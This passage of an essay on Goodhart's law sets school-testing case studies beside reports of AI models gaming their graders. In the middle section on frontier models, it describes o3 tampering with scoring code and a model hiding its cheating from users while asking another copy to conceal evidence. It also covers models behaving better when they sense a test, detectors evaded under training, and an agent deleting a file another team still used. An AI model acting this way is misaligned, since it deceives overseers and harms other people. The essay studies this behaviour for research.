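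Limiting the divergence still helps somewhat, whatever the flaw. Wahi notes that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width *w*, optimisation can change the average overestimate by at most *w* × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats. If *w* is 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.1. The bound doesn't cover any overestimate that existed before optimisation. It also doesn't apply to a cap on edits to a prompt, since one new line can change a model's behaviour more than a page of additions.

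Wahi does not rank the three methods by safety. People can read a prompt but not a model's weights, and selection can return only answers the model already produces. Many developers combine the methods, which can compound a flaw. A prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favour it, and training on the selected answers may make it permanent.

### Models that game their graders

In the gold-model experiments, answers got gradually worse. Since late 2024, researchers have also reported many cases in which *frontier models*, the most capable of their time, exploited flaws in their tasks. Some models interfered with the grading or found the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

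METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating in 0.7% of the runs by OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher because o3 could see all of the scoring code on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them.

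These were causal shortcuts. The score was supposed to depend on the program o3 wrote, but o3 raised it by interfering with the grading process, like the head teacher who alters the mark book. Some scores were impossibly high, which helped METR find the shortcuts, but the link to the goal broke because o3 interfered with the grading, not because the scores were high.

It is less clear whether o3's behaviour was also adversarial. Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of it, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists. But o3 described its methods openly, and an agent trying to defeat the people checking its work would have had reason to hide them.

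METR also didn't observe the training that produced this behaviour. Its tests gave o3 no reward, so METR infers that earlier training had rewarded similar shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during training. Both models exploited a loophole almost every time when an extra instruction pointed towards it, but the trained models hardly ever did so after the researchers removed the instruction. Shortcuts that a model learns in training therefore don't always carry over to other conditions.

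Instructions had more effect in a later test of 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated on the other passes (37.1% of all passes), mostly by looking up published solutions or finding the answer in the test system. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that models sometimes cheated at simple puzzles even when the prompt forbade it.

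Cheating can also make an evaluator's own measure unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs that involved cheating.

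| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

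### Concealment and awareness of tests

GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to adversarial behaviour than o3 because it sometimes hid what it had done. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to the trade publication Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model often omitted or played down its cheating in summaries for users, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

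Concealment alone doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve, because training may have favoured confident summaries, which leave out anything embarrassing. A model that changes its behaviour according to what the controller can see would be better evidence of adversarial failure.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) points that way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut on one task in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. In some other tasks, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers used in its own solutions. The experiment took a couple of days and tested the sentence on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model may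 also have taken the added sentence as a reminder to follow the rules.

If models do behave better when they recognise a test, low rates of cheating are hard to interpret. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan published cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan ran every model through the same 25 scenarios, and the difference between these companies and their rivals may be a real improvement. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

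*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings found signs that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

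Gray Swan's test also covers more than one mechanism. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is closer to neglecting something unmeasured than to cheating a grader.

Training can also break the link between a detector's reading and the cheating it is a proxy for, even when the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two ways of using detectors that look for signs of cheating inside a model. When the detector's reading only changed the reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three training runs. When training adjusted the model directly to lower the reading, most versions of the method eventually failed to prevent cheating. By step 720, none of the detectors used in this second way recognised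 known examples of cheating at their original thresholds, even in runs where cheating was still rare.

### When the judge shares the flaw

All the gold-model experiments measure the goal with another proxy, the gold model itself. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They measured how much the small reward models differed from the gold model, but not how much the gold model differed from what people want.

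Suppose each step of training makes answers sound more confident, which raises the proxy score by 3 points and the gold score by 1 but makes the answers 1 point less useful to people. A researcher would see the gold score rising a third as fast as the proxy score and diagnose a harmless shortfall, although every step makes the answers less useful. This kind of error is likely because the proxies learn whatever preferences the gold model has, including bad ones, even if a larger gold model, like the one Aouad and colleagues used, has fewer of them.

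The gold model can also score answers too low. Strong optimisation produces answers that may differ as much from the gold model's training data as from the proxy's. Some of the measured decline could therefore be the gold model's error, and these experiments cannot show how much.

Counts of cheating depend on imperfect judges too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. Unclear cases are harder to judge, such as when o3 sometimes tried to read answers that did not exist, which METR decided to count as cheating. METR also compared two detection methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, one found two more, and the other found one more, but it is unknown how many cases both missed.

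## Which tests can tell the mechanisms apart?

Different mechanisms can cause the same fall in the goal, so choosing a remedy requires evidence that one mechanism predicts and the others do not. Labelling a failure does not provide that evidence. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) sorts the failures of AI coding agents into regressional, extremal and causal types. It defines a regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under optimisation pressure, which can happen under any mechanism. It defines an extremal failure as one where more optimisation makes the outcome worse past some threshold, and it classes as extremal 2,243 runs where an agent wrote hollow code that passed the checks. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, these runs look more like causal failures, because the agents raised the proxy without making the code work.

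### Measuring again

Selected noise is the easiest mechanism to test for, because luck doesn't repeat. In the invented school, pupils who score 20 points above the mean on one test will average only 16 points above it on a second test of the same kind, because their knowledge is the same but the marking errors are new. The first score therefore overstated their knowledge by 4 points. If the marking were perfectly accurate and part of their score came from exam technique, they would score 20 points above the mean again.

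The second measurement's errors must be independent of the first's. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. A developer would need a second reward model trained on different judgements, and would still miss any bias that both sets of judges shared.

Errors in extreme cases do repeat. In the homework example, the school's straight line overestimates the gain by 0.4 points at four hours a week and by 12.4 at ten. Another thousand pupils with ten hours of homework would show almost the same gap. The school should also recheck the programmes of up to four hours. If pupils in those programmes now gain less than they used to, distance from the original data cannot be the whole explanation.

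To detect heavy-tailed errors, a controller has to measure the goal directly among the top scorers at several thresholds and check whether the goal's average eventually falls back towards the whole pool's average as the threshold rises. The goal could also fall because its relation to the proxy bends, but then the top scorers would still score high if the controller measured the proxy again.

### Changing the measure or hiding it

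A randomised trial can test for a broken causal link. The school could teach reading to a randomly chosen half of its pupils and check whether their history knowledge rises along with their scores, then run a second trial with coaching in test technique. Each trial tests only one way of raising the score, so a good result for reading lessons wouldn't show that coaching also improves history knowledge.

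If the failure comes from people responding to a rule, it should appear only where they know the rule. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests keeping a measure secret, choosing part of it after the work is finished, or setting its weights at random. These methods are mainly meant to prevent gaming, but Manheim notes that randomly assigning different measures to different groups also helps in analysing the results. If two groups of schools take the same test and only one group knows it counts, noise and extreme cases should affect both groups alike.

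Secret measures tend not to stay secret, because people can work them out from who receives the rewards, and managers whose own results depend on the score have a reason to reveal them. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when the controller uses them once and then changes them, as schools do with exam questions. Even then, people who know the usual types of question have an advantage.

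Telling gaming from neglect takes two extra, unrewarded measures. One should cover the same skill as the rewarded test in a different form, and the other should cover work that the reward omits. If teachers have neglected essays to teach facts, pupils will do better on any test of facts and worse on essays. If they have only taught exam technique, pupils will do no better on an unfamiliar test of facts. Hiding the rewarded measure can't separate gaming from neglect, since both depend on people knowing what counts.

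In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues recommend checking a state's results with outside tests from time to time, a practice known as *audit testing*. Jacob used both kinds of comparison in Chicago in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002). Manheim also suggests measuring neglected subjects, but would count their scores towards the reward. This may protect those subjects, but it also makes their scores targets.

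### The test for controlled variables

Successful feedback is harder to identify by reducing the pressure. In the invented house, cutting the thermostat's gain from 100 to 10 raises the correlation between reading and temperature from zero to 0.63 and makes the temperature less steady. But weaker selection on a score with thin-tailed noise also leads to a higher correlation among the selected cases and a worse result on the goal. Kennaway describes a more specific method, the Test for the Controlled Variable, which comes from the work of William Powers:

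1. Choose a variable that something may be controlling, and a disturbance that ought to change it by a known physical route.
2. Work out how far the variable should move if nothing opposes the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it small and slow enough for a controller to handle.
4. See how far the variable moves. If it stays steady or moves much less than expected, something may be controlling it.
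5. Look for something else that changes in a way that opposes the disturbance. This may be the controller's output.
6. Investigate what the controller senses, what value it aims for and how it produces its output.

Suppose someone opens a window that would cool the house by 5 degrees if it were unheated. If a thermostat with a gain of 100 controls the furnace, the temperature falls by only 0.05 degrees and the furnace burns more fuel. Seeing both effects suggests that a thermostat is at work. The test would miss it if the window were open for only a few seconds and the furnace took an hour to respond.

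The last step can be difficult because, as Kennaway notes, the controller may sense something close to the variable under study rather than the variable itself. A thermostat, for example, senses only its own temperature, so a candle placed near it makes the furnace burn less, just as a crowd of people or a warm day would. Someone who saw only the candle's effect might look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles.

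The same test can reveal an opponent. In the earlier office example, the landlord lowers the thermostat setting by 3 degrees, but the room stays at 22°C. Something must be keeping it there, and if the landlord looked for what else changed at the same time, they would find the tenant's ice.

Hidden control can also spoil a randomised trial. Suppose researchers randomly give electric heaters to half of a group of well-controlled houses. Each heater would warm its house by 2 degrees on its own, but the thermostats reduce the furnaces' output, so the temperature rises by only 0.02 degrees. The researchers might conclude that heaters don't warm houses. A controller should therefore check for feedback before deciding that a causal link is broken.

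### The tests in one table

Giving a controller finer readings or more responses tests whether it has too little capacity. This would have helped the school whose test showed only how many kinds of help a pupil needed, but not the thermostat beside the candle, because the thermostat was already holding its reading almost exactly on target.

| Mechanism | Test | Result if this mechanism is at work | Result under a rival | Origin of the test |
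|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected noise | Measure the selected cases again, with new errors | Scores fall back towards the average | Exam technique or extreme cases: scores hold up | Proposed: audits on fresh cases |
| Heavy-tailed error | Measure the goal among top scorers at rising thresholds | Goal falls back towards the pool's average | Thin-tailed, independent error: goal keeps rising | Inferred from the tail theorems |
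| Extreme cases | Compare errors inside and outside the original range | Small errors inside, large and repeatable errors outside | Broken causal link: errors inside the range too | Inferred from the definition |
| Broken causal link | Raise the measure in randomly chosen cases | Score rises, goal does not | Working link: both rise | Inferred from the definition |
| Response by agents | Hide the measure, or vary it at random between groups | Failure only where people know the rule | Noise or extreme cases: knowing the rule makes no difference | Proposed: Manheim |
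| Neglect of unmeasured work | Add unrewarded measures of the rewarded skill and of the omitted work | Rewarded skill improves, omitted work suffers | Gaming: no improvement on the second measure of the rewarded skill | Proposed: Klein and colleagues, Jacob |
| Successful feedback | Disturb the system, then reduce the gain | Goal barely moves until the gain is lower | No control: goal moves by the full expected amount | Disturbance proposed: Kennaway; change of gain inferred |
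| Too little capacity | Give the controller finer readings or more responses | Goal improves with the same target | Flawed proxy: proxy improves, goal does not | Inferred from the definition |

Mechanisms often occur together, so asking how much each contributes is more useful than asking which one is present. Suppose a college admits applicants who average 20 points above the mean on its entrance test. They average 16 points above the mean on a new version of the test and 10 on an unfamiliar kind of test in the same subject. Luck then accounts for 4 points of the original 20-point lead, and familiarity with the format accounts for at most 6, since the unfamiliar test may also cover slightly different knowledge.

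### High-stakes tests in Chicago

Chicago's public schools are a real case with enough data to work through most of the table. In 1996–97 the city attached serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam it had used for years. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

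By 2000, Chicago's scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.20 higher in reading than Jacob predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds. Scores in other large Midwestern cities stayed roughly level. Selected noise can't explain a rise that covered a whole district and grew over four years. Extreme cases probably don't explain it either, since the average Chicago pupil started below the national norm.

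Jacob also used a state exam that covered the same subjects but had no part in the new policy. Scores on that exam showed no comparable jump, and after allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimated that the policy had slightly lowered them. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the Iowa test.

Some pupils in 1994, 1996 and 1998 took the same version of that test, so Jacob could compare their answers to identical questions. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills but only 1.7 on estimation, interpreting data and solving problems. The state exam put less emphasis on plain computation, which helps explain why its results didn't rise sharply.

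In reading, the improvement was similar for every type of question but larger near the end of the exam. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth and by 6.7 in the last. Jacob attributes this to effort, since pupils who once gave up near the end now had a reason to keep concentrating. Random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains.

Jacob had no group of schools that didn't know the rule, but other evidence suggests that agents responded to it. Gains were larger in the low-scoring schools, which had the most to lose. The share of pupils in special education, whose results often didn't count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Schools also held back more pupils in grades where the policy didn't require it. Cheating by teachers increased too, but it explains very little of the improvement, according to an earlier study by Jacob and Steven Levitt.

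Schools neglected science and social studies, which carried no consequences under the policy, only relative to maths and reading. Scores rose in all four subjects, but they rose two to four times as much in maths and reading. Low-achieving pupils gained less in science and social studies than their classmates did, which suggests that schools moved these pupils' time towards maths and reading.

The best explanation is therefore that teachers concentrated on the skills the Iowa test rewarded and pupils also tried harder on the day. Chicago introduced the policy everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the goal. Correct answers on fractions rose by 5.7 points, and a pupil who can now add fractions has learned something real. But if the city mainly wanted pupils to solve unfamiliar problems, it gained much less than the scores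 suggested.

### An audit in Texas

Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared results on Texas's own tests with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which had no consequences for pupils or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national assessment they rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as scores across the country. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved substantially more than the country as a whole on the national assessment, but its gains on the state test were larger still.

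The team also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The correlations between two maths tests and a science test show why it matters whether researchers compare pupils or schools.

| Pair of tests | Correlation between pupils' scores | Correlation between schools' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside maths test and outside science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths test and outside maths test | 0.46 | 0.02 |

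Averaging over a school cancels much of the luck in individual scores, so correlations between school averages are usually higher than those between pupils' scores, as they were for the two outside tests. The correlation between the two maths tests instead fell to 0.02, so pupils' luck can't explain the disagreement. Something must have affected whole schools differently, and intensive preparation for the state test is a plausible cause. But the schools were not a representative sample, and with only 20 of them the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

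Klein and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Test preparation fits the evidence, but some pupils had also reached the top of the state test's scale, which would narrow the score gap between ethnic groups without any change in what pupils knew.

Audit results can also be interpreted in different ways. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, Klein and colleagues' findings seemed to contradict those of another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, which had celebrated Texas's gains on the national assessment. Klein and colleagues reply that the two teams asked different questions. Grissmer's team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, and a state can do well in that comparison even if its own test exaggerates its progress.

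### A probe of a self-improving agent

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) used fresh measurement to look for a Goodhart effect in an AI agent that shops in a simulated online store. The agent keeps a library of small skills, each with settings such as a price limit. A language model proposes changes to the skills, and a *gate* accepts a change only if it raises the agent's average reward on 20 test tasks. That average is the proxy, and the goal is to do well on shopping tasks in general.

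Wang's theory gives two reasons why such an agent might stop improving. Either the gate stops accepting changes, or it goes on accepting changes that improve results on its own tasks but not on others. Over six runs, the average gain at the gate was 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the result on 60 fresh tasks was a loss of 0.0486. Wang takes this as an early sign of a Goodhart effect and considers three other readings:

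- **Evaluation noise.** Wang argues that noise could not produce opposite signs at these magnitudes.
- **A change in the tasks.** Wang rules this out as a major cause because the same generator produced both sets from the same products.
- **Regression to the mean.** Wang accepts that this is happening but treats it as the Goodhart effect itself, since the gate selects changes by their results on its own tasks.

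The argument about noise is weak. If a change had no effect, two noisy measurements of it would have opposite signs about half the time, and one extra success in 20 tasks raises the average reward by 0.05. The gain at the gate is also hard to reconcile with Wang's other records. In a table of six runs, the gate accepted 17 changes with an average gain of about 0.04, so the smaller figure may come from runs made before Wang corrected an error in the gate.

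Even if the gap is real, the probe can't distinguish selected noise from other mechanisms, because Wang's definition includes both. Noise alone could explain the loss. If the gate picked changes purely by luck, the picked changes would have the same average effect on fresh tasks as all the proposed changes, and that average would be negative if most proposals do harm.

Rerunning the accepted versions on the original 20 tasks, with new random choices, would help tell the mechanisms apart. If their scores fell, the gate had selected versions that scored well by luck. If their scores stayed high on those tasks but were lower on new ones, the changes had fitted peculiarities of the original 20.

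### A diagnostic that shared the proxy's flaw

A diagnostic can fail for the same reason as the proxy it checks. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the reply. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

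The Confidence Theater Score was designed to detect this kind of failure. It measures how lawyerly a reply looks on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depends almost entirely on length. Training pushed length up until most replies reached the maximum, and the average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The rise was a warning that something had changed, but nearly every reply now had almost the same score, so the score could not be used to identify the wrong ones.

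Their citation check was no better. It accepted all 12 case names that a program extracted from one set of replies, including *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The check required only that each party's name in a case have at least three letters.

Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy. The diagnostics that showed the reward diverging from accuracy used the correct answers, so they required measuring the goal.

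The cause of the missing answers is still uncertain. The instructions required the answer at the end of the reply, and replies were limited to 256 tokens. In the second half of training, they averaged 250. The model may have learned not to commit itself, or it may have written so much that the limit cut the answer off. If the limit was the cause, the answer and the rest of the reply competed for the same tokens, much as facts and essays competed for the history teacher's time.

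Sahoo and Shenk propose retesting the trained model with a higher output limit. If the answers reappear, the old limit was cutting them off. If the model keeps writing until it reaches the new limit, the result is unclear. They also suggest asking for the answer first as a remedy, which would also help distinguish the two explanations.

The paper is cautious about whether the model could still reason. After training, the model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions and got 65.7% of those right, compared with 55.6% before training. In a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

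### What ordinary data cannot show

Some failures can't be detected until optimisation is strong enough to cause them. Maier and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for general-purpose AI. Nobody can express everything people want as a formula, so the gap between that goal and the proxy can't be written as a formula either. This leaves the shape of the gap's tail unknown, so nobody can tell at what point more optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation in advance, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

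People may be able to measure something they can't define, and the argument doesn't rule this out. An experienced lawyer can judge an answer without a formula for good legal advice, and a developer could use such judgements to estimate the gap in a sample of cases. The greater difficulty is that the important errors may be too rare to appear in the sample.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has an error from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest have small normal errors. A developer who checks 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of finding none of the heavy-tailed errors, in which case the data will look normal. A search through a million candidates will include about 100 with heavy-tailed errors, and one of these will probably score highest. Checking the top-scoring candidates as the search gets larger would reveal the problem, but only after it has occurred. That may be soon enough for a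 shopping agent, but not for a system that could cause irreversible harm.

A test can also stop working because it has become a target itself. Chicago's state exam had this problem to some extent. Jacob notes that newspapers compared schools by their state exam results every year, and that in 1995 the state began using these results to put weak schools on a watch list. Schools may therefore have prepared for the state exam before 1997 and then switched to preparing for the Iowa test. This would have held down the state results after the policy began, even if pupils' general skills were improving.

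The national assessment that Klein and colleagues used was better protected. Each pupil answered only a sample of the questions, outside staff usually ran the sessions, and no pupil, school or district received a score, so teachers had little reason to prepare for it. With this design, the researchers could use the assessment to cast doubt on Texas's gains but not to identify the schools responsible.
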